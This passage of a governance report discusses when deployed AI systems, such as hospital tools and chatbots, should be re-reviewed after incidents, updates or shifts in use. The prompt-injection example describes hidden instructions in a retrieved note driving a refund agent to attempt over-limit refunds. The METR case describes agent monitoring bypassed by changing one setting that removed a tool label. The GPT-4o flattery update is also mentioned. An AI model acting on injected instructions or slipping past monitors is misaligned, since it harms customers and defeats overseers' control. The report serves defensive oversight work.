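A committee that asks for more reports to remedy under-reporting may receive more than it can use. The research boards that changed nothing after 53 adverse-event reports seldom knew how many patients a trial had enrolled, and a count of AI incidents is just as hard to interpret if the committee doesn't know how much people use the system.

Suppose the hospital's staff report 4 omissions in March, when the tool wrote 2,000 summaries, and 12 in October, when it wrote 12,000. The rate of reported omissions fell from 2 to 1 per 1,000 summaries, even though the number of reports tripled.

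The usage figure has to include the places that reported nothing. The Mumbai audit gives a rate of deviations per participant, but it counts only 338 participants for 406 investigator-initiated studies, so it almost certainly leaves out participants from most of the studies that reported nothing. A vendor would make the same mistake if it divided its incidents by only the summaries written at hospitals that had complained.

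Even a correct rate is based on reports, and the share of incidents that people report can change. A hospital can estimate this share by checking a random sample. Suppose a pharmacist compares 200 randomly chosen summaries from a month's 4,000 with the patients' records and finds four omissions. That suggests about 80 omissions in the whole month, so if staff reported eight, they reported about one in ten. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only four omissions. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 200, but even 20 is well above the eight reported.

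Rare faults need pooled analysis, which combines reports from many users. Suppose 40 hospitals use the tool, each sees one missed allergy a year on average, and an update then doubles the rate. No single hospital could tell, since one extra case could easily be chance. Across all 40, the expected number of cases per quarter rises from 10 to 20. If the update had made no difference, the chance of seeing 20 or more cases in a quarter would be less than 1%.

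The vendor is best placed to pool these reports but has an interest in playing them down, so a regulator or a group of customers should see them too. The value of pooling also depends on the quality of the reports. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the FDA's adverse-event database in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* and concluded that the existing system could not properly assess the safety of AI devices.

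Near-miss reports provide evidence before anyone is hurt. If pharmacists catch nine out of ten missed allergies, the hospital will have about nine near misses for every patient who receives the wrong drug. Staff may also be more willing to report an error they caught than one that harmed a patient. The drawback is the number of reports, so a near miss should take a minute to log, and the committee should look at monthly totals instead of discussing each case.

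Repeated minor events can trigger a re-review once their total reaches a set threshold. Suppose the hospital normally gets two reports of minor omissions a month and sets the threshold at six. If the underlying rate stays the same, chance alone will produce six or more reports in a month about once every five years. If the rate triples, the hospital has about a 55% chance of reaching the threshold each month, so it will usually reach it within two months.

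The committee should first ask whether staff have started reporting a larger share of omissions. A training session that persuades them to report three in ten instead of one in ten will triple the reports, even though the tool has not changed. The pharmacist's random sample would show whether omissions themselves had increased. Without that check, the hospital might restrict the tool only because staff had become more conscientious about reporting.

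A single serious event, such as a death that the tool may have caused, should be enough to trigger a re-review. Minor errors, such as misspelled street names, matter only if they keep happening. Sorting reports this way leaves the committee with a few individual cases and a short table of rates, which it can realistically read.

### Acting after the harm

The basic objection to an incident trigger is that somebody usually has to be harmed before the re-review starts. The total harm depends on how many people the fault affects each day and how long it takes to notice it, decide what to do and stop it. Quick reporting shortens only part of that time.

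Waiting for an incident before re-reviewing a system is acceptable when each harm is small or reversible, people notice it soon and someone can stop the system quickly. An update that makes summaries too long meets all three conditions. So does a tool that sometimes books appointments in the wrong room, as long as patients find the right one in time. Testing for every such fault would take more work than fixing each one after the first few complaints.

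The GPT-4o update met only some of these conditions. Users noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI still had the previous version ready. But the update reached a huge number of people at once, and supporting someone's delusions or impulsive decisions can do damage that a rollback does not repair. Releasing the update to a small share of users first would have limited the exposure, provided that OpenAI looked at more than whether those users liked the answers.

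Incidents are a poor trigger for re-review when harms take a long time to appear. Suppose a screening tool misses 50 tumours a year that doctors would have found, and patients typically develop symptoms two years later. By the time the first symptoms appear, the tool will have missed about 100 tumours. To find the misses sooner, the hospital would need to compare a sample of the tool's results with those of experienced radiologists from the start. Like scheduled reviews, incident reports come too late to prevent the catastrophes that the state laws address.

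Counting a failed safeguard as an incident answers part of the objection. OpenAI's September pause worked this way, since a false assumption about internet access was enough to stop the work. The hospital could re-review its tool whenever a missing allergy gets past the automatic drug check, even if a pharmacist then catches it.

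## Re-review when the use changes

An approved system can become unsafe even if its software never changes and nobody reports a fault. New people may start using it, its users may give it new tasks, or it may move to a hospital or office that works differently. People may also use it for the same job far more often, as when doctors implanted an experimental device in three times the approved number of subjects.

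Growing reliance is harder to notice. Suppose the hospital's tool writes 12,000 summaries a month and 1% of them, or 120, leave out something serious. If doctors check every summary and catch nine in ten of these omissions, 12 get through. If they come to trust the tool and check only one summary in ten, about 109 get through. The tool's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the tool alone would not detect the ninefold rise in the risk to patients.

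### Inputs, correct answers and purpose

The right check depends on what has shifted.

| What has shifted | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The emergency department sees more elderly patients with very long records | Test the tool on the cases that have become more common |
| The correct answer for a given input | New guidance makes kidney results essential before doctors prescribe a common drug, so a summary without them is no longer good enough | Have doctors write new correct answers and score the tool against those |
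| The purpose | Billing staff use the summaries to settle insurance claims | Decide whether the existing evidence supports this use, and gather more if it does not |

A large shift in inputs can be harmless if the system handles the new cases as well as the old ones. Engineers can also misread the cause of a shift and make the wrong repair. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, cites research on models that estimate disease risk. If the mix of patients has changed but engineers think the disease itself has become more common, they may adjust the predicted risks and make them less accurate.

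A system's accuracy can't show whether a new use of it is acceptable. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long people stay in a job. An employer starts to treat a low prediction as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence. The predictions may still be accurate, but people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so the predictions never supported a judgement about character.

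### Sepsis alerts before and during COVID-19

Tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are the best-measured case of these problems. Epic Systems, an electronic health records software company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk from data in the record and can alert staff when the score passes a set level.

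In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospitalizations there. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The company and the researchers were testing the model against different definitions of sepsis. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would therefore have approved the model for predicting something other than what its doctors wanted to know, and that approval would have been unsound even if nothing changed later.

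The pandemic then changed which patients hospitals treated. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

| Daily figures across the 24 hospitals | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
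|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Patients with a sepsis alert | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

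The study did not compare the alerts with diagnoses, so it does not show whether the model had become less accurate. Even if every alert was right, the hospitals' response procedures may not have suited patients with a virus, because they were designed for bacterial sepsis. Either way, the use had changed enough to justify a re-review.

These results describe the original model, which Epic replaced with a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. More than 100 health care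 organizations still used the old version in August 2025, so the early results were still relevant to them.

The new version's results also varied widely between hospitals, even though each site had adjusted it to its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's setting. A health system that extends an approved model to a newly acquired hospital should therefore treat this as a change of use and test the model there, even though the software is identical.

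### Early signs that a model no longer fits

Newer studies have looked for signs that appear before patients are harmed. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at a Russian medical centre for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, even though nobody retrained them or changed their settings.

For the system that predicted which patients would need intensive care within a day, AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months. But a measure of calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The ideal is 1, and a lower figure means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. After that, AUROC averaged 0.78 and the calibration measure averaged 0.71. The system could still rank patients quite well, but a ward that acted on every predicted risk above 20% would have acted on the wrong patients.

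This is a problem for monitoring plans that use only an AUROC threshold. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan that requires a new validation if AUROC falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10%. The lowest AUROC in Kopanitsa's study was 0.75, so that threshold would not have caught the decline in any of the four systems. The plan also includes a quarterly calibration check, which could have caught it.

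The decline had little connection with changes in patients' demographics and a much stronger one with missing and late data, especially recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Kopanitsa studied only four anonymous systems at one organization, and the associations do not prove that missing data caused the decline. But a hospital can count missing inputs easily and immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses took between two and eight weeks for one of the systems. If the hospital's new allergy form leads nurses to leave more fields blank, a daily count of blank fields would show it long before anyone had checked the summaries.

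It is hard to guess which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts death within two weeks. Its detector compares the model's recent outputs with earlier ones, so it can be used before anyone knows which patients died. The detector found no shift when two hospitals replaced a common heart test with a more sensitive one, but it did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. After that change, the model also became less accurate for several groups of patients.

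Once staff act on a model's predictions, patient outcomes become less reliable as evidence of how well the model works. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) examine this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Suppose a correct alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. The records will then count the alert as a false alarm, so a good model can appear less accurate as staff rely on it more.

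### How the use of chatbots has changed

A sepsis model has a single task, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has to find out what people use it for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic and purpose. Between June 2024 and June 2025, daily messages on personal accounts rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%.

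Most of that shift came from existing users changing what they used ChatGPT for, not from new users with different habits. A developer that monitored only new sign-ups would have missed most of it.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is a running total, so it can only rise. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, so English-only safety tests would not cover most people's use of the product.

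Health is an example of a use that can outgrow earlier tests. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages concerned health care, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. Users are less likely to be able to check an answer with a doctor at those times. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks in early 2026. Tests designed for occasional questions may not suit people who rely on the answers, though these figures don't show that OpenAI failed to test for these uses.

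A small share of messages can also involve many people. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, but at June 2025 volume that would be about 50 million messages a day. The study left out users who gave their age as under 18, so it cannot show how much children turn to ChatGPT for advice or company.

### The population stability index

A developer or hospital that records how people use a system still needs a rule for how much change is too much. The population stability index (PSI) reduces a change in a set of shares to one number. Banks use it to check whether their current borrowers still resemble those for whom they built a credit model. For each category, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old one, and then adds up the results:

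PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose an assistant's use was 60% coding, 30% writing and 10% health questions when reviewers approved it, and is now 40% coding, 30% writing and 30% health questions.

| Use | Old share | New share | Change | ln(new / old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.405 | 0.081 |
| Writing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
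| Health | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 1.099 | 0.220 |
| Total | | | | | 0.30 |

The coding and health shares each changed by 20 points, but health adds almost three times as much to the index because its share tripled. A falling share also adds to the index, since a negative change times a negative logarithm is positive.

By custom, an index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 signals a substantial change. At 0.30, the assistant would be due for a re-review. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these levels to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who did not link them to any defined amount of change or to the effects of chance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that people use the levels without considering how often they cause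 false alarms or missed changes.

False alarms are much more common in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases spread over ten equally common categories. The index reached 0.25 in 24% of the samples, although nothing had changed. With 200 cases, it almost never did. A ward that classifies 50 summaries a month should therefore not treat 0.25 as an alarm. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes a better approach, setting the alarm level by the number of cases and categories.

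A large sample removes most of the effect of chance, but 0.25 may still be the wrong level. The index is only 0.17 for ChatGPT's move from 53% to 73% non-work use. It is about 0.10 for the jump in sepsis alerts at the 24 hospitals, if each patient is counted as either having an alert or not. One of the health systems found that change serious enough to switch the alerts off.

The choice of categories matters just as much. If the developer in the example had counted writing and health together as "everyday help", the index would have been 0.16 instead of 0.30. Real categories can hide changes in the same way. A different study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), based on conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that OpenAI's category "Practical Guidance" does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice.

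### Separate limits for dangerous uses

The index is least useful for rare uses that could do great harm. If requests for help with dangerous chemicals rise from 0.1% of messages to 0.5%, the increase adds (0.005 − 0.001) × ln 5, or about 0.006, to the index. That is around one-fortieth of 0.25, the customary alarm level. These requests would have to reach about 6% of all messages, sixty times their original share, to raise the index to 0.25 by themselves.

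The index also doesn't measure growth in total use. If the dangerous share stays at 0.1% while total use rises sixfold, about as much as ChatGPT's did in a year, there are six times as many dangerous requests but the index is still zero. It can't be calculated at all for a use that nobody made of the system when reviewers approved it, because the formula would divide by zero.

High-stakes uses therefore need their own limits, preferably on both their number and their share. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about 10 dangerous requests if their share were 0.1%, and about 50 if it were 0.5%. If the developer draws such a sample every month and sets the alarm at 20 dangerous requests, a steady share of 0.1% would set it off by chance about once in 24 years. A rise to 0.5% would almost certainly set it off in the first month.

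That calculation assumes the developer can recognize dangerous requests perfectly. If its classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred, it will flag about 100 harmless messages in every sample, and the alarm at 20 will go off every month. Someone then has to check the flagged messages, either by reading them or with a more accurate classifier.

Some limits can be set without statistics. The hospital approved its tool for adults, so its limit for summaries of children's records can be zero. The patient's age is already in the record, so the software could block these summaries until the committee has considered the new use.

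### Who can see the shift

The developer of an online chatbot can see what people ask but often can't tell why. A question about the lethal dose of a drug could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. The hospital knows who its staff are and which decisions they make, but it sees only a small part of how a product is used. If a vendor builds the hospital's tool on another company's model, the hospital, the vendor and the model's developer each see something the others do not.

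Published usage data have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers personal accounts but excludes business accounts and the company's coding product, Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understate business and technical uses.

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may not see how people use it. A company that runs the model for its staff can still keep records, but nobody monitors a person who runs it on their own laptop. The developer would have to learn about new uses from surveys, public incidents and conversations that people agree to share, and it could not withdraw the copies that people already have.

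Outsiders can also study closed models through shared conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose creators gave people free access to chatbots if they agreed to have their chats recorded. People who agree to this may well avoid the most private subjects, so the collection can show that a use exists but not reliably how common it is.

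### The privacy cost of looking

To find out whether people have started to rely on a chatbot for medical or emotional advice, a person or an automated system has to examine conversations on those subjects. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that many people discuss sensitive subjects with ChatGPT despite clear reservations about its privacy. They judged the sharing of their conversations mainly by its terms, such as whether they had consented and whether the data were anonymous.

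No one read the messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied. A program removed personal details, language models sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories. They also left out deleted conversations and users who had not allowed OpenAI to train on their messages.

Those exclusions respect people's choices but can distort the results. People who ask about abortion or suicidal thoughts may be especially likely to delete the conversation, so the figures may be least reliable for some of the most important uses. Automatic sorting also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, because nobody can compare the categories with the messages.

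Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous, because a person who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may still be easy to identify. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines a related risk by having language models predict users' demographic details from their ChatGPT conversations.

The least intrusive approach begins with information that reveals little about anyone. The hospital can count summaries by ward, patient age group and the requester's job. These counts would reveal use in the children's ward and by billing staff without anyone reading a summary. A chatbot developer could count conversations by broad topic, delete the text after sorting it, and look more closely only when a count passes its limit. This would miss changes within a broad topic, so the developer should give high-stakes uses their own categories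 from the start.

### Who has to act

Even when someone could see the shift, no one may be responsible for checking for it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, most of them in the United States, for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Nearly all who described a failing model said people had discovered the failure by chance or through improvised checks. One recalled a laboratory computer system that gave wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed the data made no sense.

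The interviews do not measure how common such failures are. But Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals might prefer not to look for them, because the law does not always hold an institution liable for harm it did not know about. Regulators have not ensured that hospitals monitor these systems either. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models for health care came with plans for monitoring after deployment.

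Responsibility should fall first on whoever decides on the new use, because they know about it earliest. If the finance department wants billing staff to use the summaries, it should have to ask the committee. A new use can have large legal consequences even when the software stays the same. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that answers questions and processes refunds. The EU's AI Act imposes fairly light duties for this use, but the agent can become a high-risk system once a company uses it in decisions about credit or insurance.

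This rule does not work for the public. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's fever can't organize a re-review, and millions of such choices can change what a product is used for without any organization deciding to change it. Only the developer can respond to their combined effect. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. A warning that the chatbot is not a doctor may affect who is liable, but it is weak evidence of how people use the product.

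OpenAI has since made health an official use with "Health in ChatGPT", a feature that lets some users connect their medical records to the chatbot. A launch like this is an obvious time for a re-review, but people were relying on ChatGPT's health answers before the feature existed. A re-review could instead have been due once health conversations reached a set number or share, whether or not OpenAI planned a health product.

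Once a re-review begins, Mukundan and colleagues would have the organization state what it now claims based on the system's output, give the evidence for that claim, and explain the evidence's limits. If the evidence falls short, the organization can narrow the use, collect more evidence or withdraw the claim. It may also have to reconsider decisions it has already made. In the hospital's case, stopping the billing staff from using summaries would protect future patients, but someone would still have to reopen the insurance claims the staff had settled using the summaries.

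## Combining the triggers in one procedure

A limit on who may use the summarizing tool would have caught the billing staff's use of it, and a fingerprint test would have caught a silent update, but neither would have caught both. An organization that wants to catch both needs several triggers, and rules for what to do when more than one fires in the same year.

### What each trigger depends on

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who must act for it to fire | Typical false alarm |
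|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow changes that nobody reported, and assumptions that have gone out of date | Problems that start and do their damage between two dates | Nobody has to notice anything | A stable system that needs no new decision |
| Change | Known updates, often before they reach users | Undisclosed updates, and changes in the people around the system | The vendor announces the change or the customer detects it | A harmless rewording |
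| Incident | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Harms that appear slowly or that nobody connects with the system | A user or employee recognizes the fault and reports it | An error that was already in the patient's record |
| Usage | New users, new tasks and heavier use | New uses that fall within an old category | Someone counts the uses and compares them with the approved ones | A seasonal rise, such as questions about flu |

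Every trigger except the date relies on someone noticing a problem and passing it on. For example, eight of the nine AI providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored publish release notes, but only two flag the changes that affect safety.

Adding triggers helps less if they miss the same problems. Suppose the change trigger misses 40% of problems and the incident trigger misses 50%. If the misses are independent, 20% of problems escape both. But a busy department that ignores the vendor's emails may also ignore complaints, and then as many as 40% could escape both. Srivastava applies the same bound to safeguards and would not assume that they fail independently without evidence. A set review date is useful partly because it fails for different reasons than the other two triggers.

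Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, make a similar comparison for outside reviews of AI companies. Reviews after an event depend on the developer to report it. Reviews by occasional invitation let the developer choose moments when it expects good results. A fixed schedule reduces both problems but gives the developer time to tidy up before each review. Charnock and colleagues would prefer evaluators to be present all the time, as at US nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors. Until that is feasible, they recommend periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events.

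### How R-BED combines them

R-BED, Srivastava's method for deployment decisions, builds the triggers into the approval. Each approval must record who authorized it, what would invalidate it early, what monitoring would detect those conditions, and when it expires, after which the deployment counts as unapproved.

His invented example is a customer service agent that can pay refunds. In testing, instructions hidden in a retrieved note lead the agent to attempt an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 trials. The company adds a separate check on its server, which blocks all 60 attempts in a later test. The company then approves the agent to handle 5% of customer requests for 30 days. The approval ends early if an over-limit refund goes through, if the model, a tool or the server check changes version, or if a monitoring drill fails.

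R-BED keeps four activities separate:

- **Calendar review** establishes whether the approval and its evidence are still current.
- **Continuous monitoring** shows whether a measurement has crossed a set threshold.
- **Scheduled challenge** uses drills and deliberate failures to find out whether safeguards and monitors still work.
- **Event-triggered reassessment** establishes whether particular evidence still holds after a change, an incident or a shift in conditions.

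Monitoring can't replace challenge, though the two are easy to confuse, because a broken monitor raises no alarms. Charnock and colleagues describe a case from March 2026, when an evaluator from METR spent three weeks trying to get around Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. One monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting removed the label and let the agent work unmonitored, so watching for alarms could not have revealed the gap.

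The amount of work R-BED requires after a change depends on the size of the change and on how much each piece of evidence relies on the part that changed, so not every test has to be repeated.

| How much the evidence relies on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | A person checks that it still holds | Rerun the test | The evidence no longer counts |
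| To some extent | No action | A person checks | Rerun the test |
| Barely | No action | No action | A person checks |

The schedule also depends on how much harm the system could cause. In the highest of four tiers, people review the monitoring every week, retest safeguards every month and renew the approval at least every 90 days. In the lowest, they review the monitoring and retest safeguards once a year, and an approval can last 365 days. Srivastava offers these intervals as examples for organizations to adjust.

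The benefit of this procedure is still a hypothesis. Srivastava lists seven claims that need testing, and nobody has tested any of them. One is that teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost and that doing so changes at least one decision or safeguard.

Earlier papers proposed parts of this procedure. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggested "sunset" clauses for health AI systems that nobody can monitor properly, so that each would get a short licence and then need a new validation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that each certificate state the model version, safety settings and deployment method it covers, and which changes would require a new evaluation. It also notes that there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to require one.

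### Who already does this

Duke University Health System has run a procedure of this kind for its clinical algorithms, with checkpoints that each model must pass. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that the procedure covered 52 models when Duke's team described it in print. This is good evidence that a hospital system can handle the workload, but the number of models does not show whether patients are safer.

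*AEGIS*, a proposed procedure for medical AI that keeps learning, replaces much of the committee's judgement with fixed thresholds. It can approve a new version, approve it conditionally, refer it to clinicians or reject it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. In a test on sepsis data, differences between sites led to conditional approval in the sixth round. In the seventh, performance fell below a fixed reference, so the procedure referred that version to clinicians. The test showed that the rules can produce graded decisions, but it did not show that those decisions were right.

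Systems like the hospital's summarizing tool have even less of a track record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an agent built into electronic health records. The agent's governance combines user feedback, technical monitoring and controlled experiments that a change must pass before release. According to the paper, no earlier published framework had governed a deployed clinical agent from end to end.

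### A patient-message assistant through one year

Suppose a hospital approves an assistant that answers patients' messages. The assistant replies directly to routine questions, such as how to prepare for a blood test. For questions about symptoms or medication, it drafts a reply that a nurse must approve. The approval lasts twelve months and specifies the model version, the approved uses and a maximum serious-error rate of 1.5%. In the first tests, the rate was 1.0%.

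| Month | What happens | Trigger | Depth of review | Decision | Yearly date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The vendor edits the prompt to make replies friendlier | Change | One hour: a nurse checks 50 old messages | Continue | Unchanged |
| 4 | The vendor moves to a new model version | Change | Two weeks: staff rerun every test that relies on the model, and the committee meets | Continue | Unchanged |
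| 7 | Medication questions rise from 10% to 25% of messages | Usage | One week: a pharmacist checks 300 recent drafts | Send questions about doses to a pharmacist | Unchanged |
| 9 | A harmful answer puts a patient in hospital | Incident | Direct replies stop the same day; a two-week re-review follows | Repair, retest and resume | Unchanged |
| 12 | The approval expires | Calendar | A month: the committee reviews the whole system and its use | Renew for six months, with conditions | New date set |

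The prompt edit in month 2 is tiny, but the same prompt contains the rule for recognizing urgent messages. A nurse therefore checks that messages about chest pain still reach a person. They do, so the committee does not need to meet.

In month 4, the new model's serious-error rate is 1.3%. The committee accepts this but keeps the 1.5% limit so that it doesn't rise with each version. It also keeps the date of the yearly review, because nobody has looked at how nurses use the drafts. If every model review reset that date, a vendor that released a new model every ten months could postpone the full review forever. The hospital could reasonably reset the date after a review that covered everything in the yearly review.

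By month 7, the pharmacy has shortened its telephone hours, and patients are sending the assistant their questions instead. The population stability index is about 0.16, well below the customary alarm level of 0.25, but the review still happens because the hospital set a separate limit of 15% for medication questions. The pharmacist needs recent drafts because the original test set contains few questions of this kind. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) likewise recommends using both fixed and fresh cases when an AI model grades the replies. The fixed cases show whether the grader has changed, and the fresh ones, checked by clinicians, show whether it can still be trusted on current patients.

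The harmful answer in month 9 goes to a patient on blood thinners who asks about a painkiller by brand name. The filter classes the question as routine, and the assistant replies that the painkiller is safe. The patient takes it and suffers internal bleeding. The original model gives the same answer when staff test it, so restoring the old version would not have helped. The fault is in the filter, which the month 7 reviewers had assumed would recognize every medication question. Staff also search earlier replies for brand names and contact the patients who received similar advice.

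Before direct replies resume, the filter is tested by someone who did not make the repair. It has to catch 299 varied test questions in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of medication questions. A filter that missed exactly 1% would do that only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

The yearly review finds that nurses have become worse at catching wrong drafts, which nobody had reported. The committee plants 40 wrong drafts in the nurses' queue, with a block that keeps them from reaching patients. The nurses catch 22, down from 36 of 40 in the same test before approval. At that rate, about 45% of wrong drafts would now get through, compared with 10% a year earlier. The decline did not show up in the model, the complaints or the message counts, and nurses are unlikely to report that they have become less careful. The committee gives the nurses fewer drafts per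 shift and renews approval for only six months.

### When a review is overdue

Suppose month 12 arrives and the committee hasn't met. The hospital could stop the assistant, restrict it or let it run.

Stopping the assistant when its approval expires gives everyone a strong reason to hold the review on time, but late paperwork can then deprive patients of a useful tool, just as it halted studies at the VA. Letting the assistant keep running avoids that harm but makes the expiry date non-binding.

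US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards such as testing and monitoring in place for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports how agencies responded. The VA said it had complied for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and it had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one and had not met all the requirements for another. A few agencies appear to have missed the deadline.

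The deadline was for first-time compliance, so agencies' responses to it are only indirect evidence about re-review. Still, they suggest that the threat of having to stop using a system leads agencies to withdraw some systems and gives them a reason to relabel others. The new labels may be correct, since the two relabeled systems at the Department of Energy were general office tools from Microsoft. But someone other than the system's owner should check any reclassification made close to a deadline.

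A restriction is often the best default, as long as it blocks the dangerous use. Srivastava points out that limiting a system to 5% of users reduces the scale of harm but doesn't make the system safer for those users. The hospital could let an assistant that is overdue for review answer questions about appointments while nurses write all medical replies. US bank regulators accept a similar compromise for urgent uses of a model that nobody has validated yet. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* suggests telling users about the model's limitations and adding controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

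The hospital could also tighten the restriction in steps. From the due date, no new department may adopt the assistant. Medical drafts stop after 30 days, and all use stops after 60. Any extension should have a named approver, a written reason and an end date. These steps work only if nurses can handle the messages without the assistant, so the hospital needs a plan for safely removing the assistant before adopting it. The 2021 framework that proposed sunset clauses also suggests using such a plan if the vendor goes out of business.

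### Whether low-risk systems can skip the date

Supporters of an exemption can point to the Common Rule, which dropped yearly review for most minimal-risk studies, and to the banking guidance that the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other regulators in April 2026. That guidance sets no fixed interval for validating models. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new guidance removed the regulators' annual review requirements, though banks may keep annual reviews for some models.

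The banking guidance is a limited precedent because it excludes generative AI and agents and is too new to have produced results. It also relies on monitoring, which many hospitals lack. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous check for drift. If a hospital without monitoring drops its scheduled review date, it may have nothing left to prompt a review.

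A low-risk system could reasonably skip scheduled re-review if the hospital meets these conditions:

- The likely harms are small and reversible, and staff can switch the system off the same day.
- Someone other than its owner has classed it as low-risk, and a named person is responsible for it.
- The hospital has detected a deliberate change to a test copy, so it knows that its change trigger works.
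- A practice incident report has reached the committee.
- The software counts who uses the system and for what, and blocks or flags anything outside the approved use.

A tool that suggests meeting times could meet all of these, but the patient-message assistant could not, even in month 1, because a wrong medical answer can permanently harm a patient.

The hospital should also audit some exempt systems at random. If 8 of its 80 exempt systems should not have been exempt, auditing 8 a year gives it about a 59% chance of finding at least one of them in the first year. This takes a tenth of the work of reviewing all 80. However, each system would wait ten years for an audit on average, which is acceptable only if its possible harms really are small.

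### Who pays and who decides

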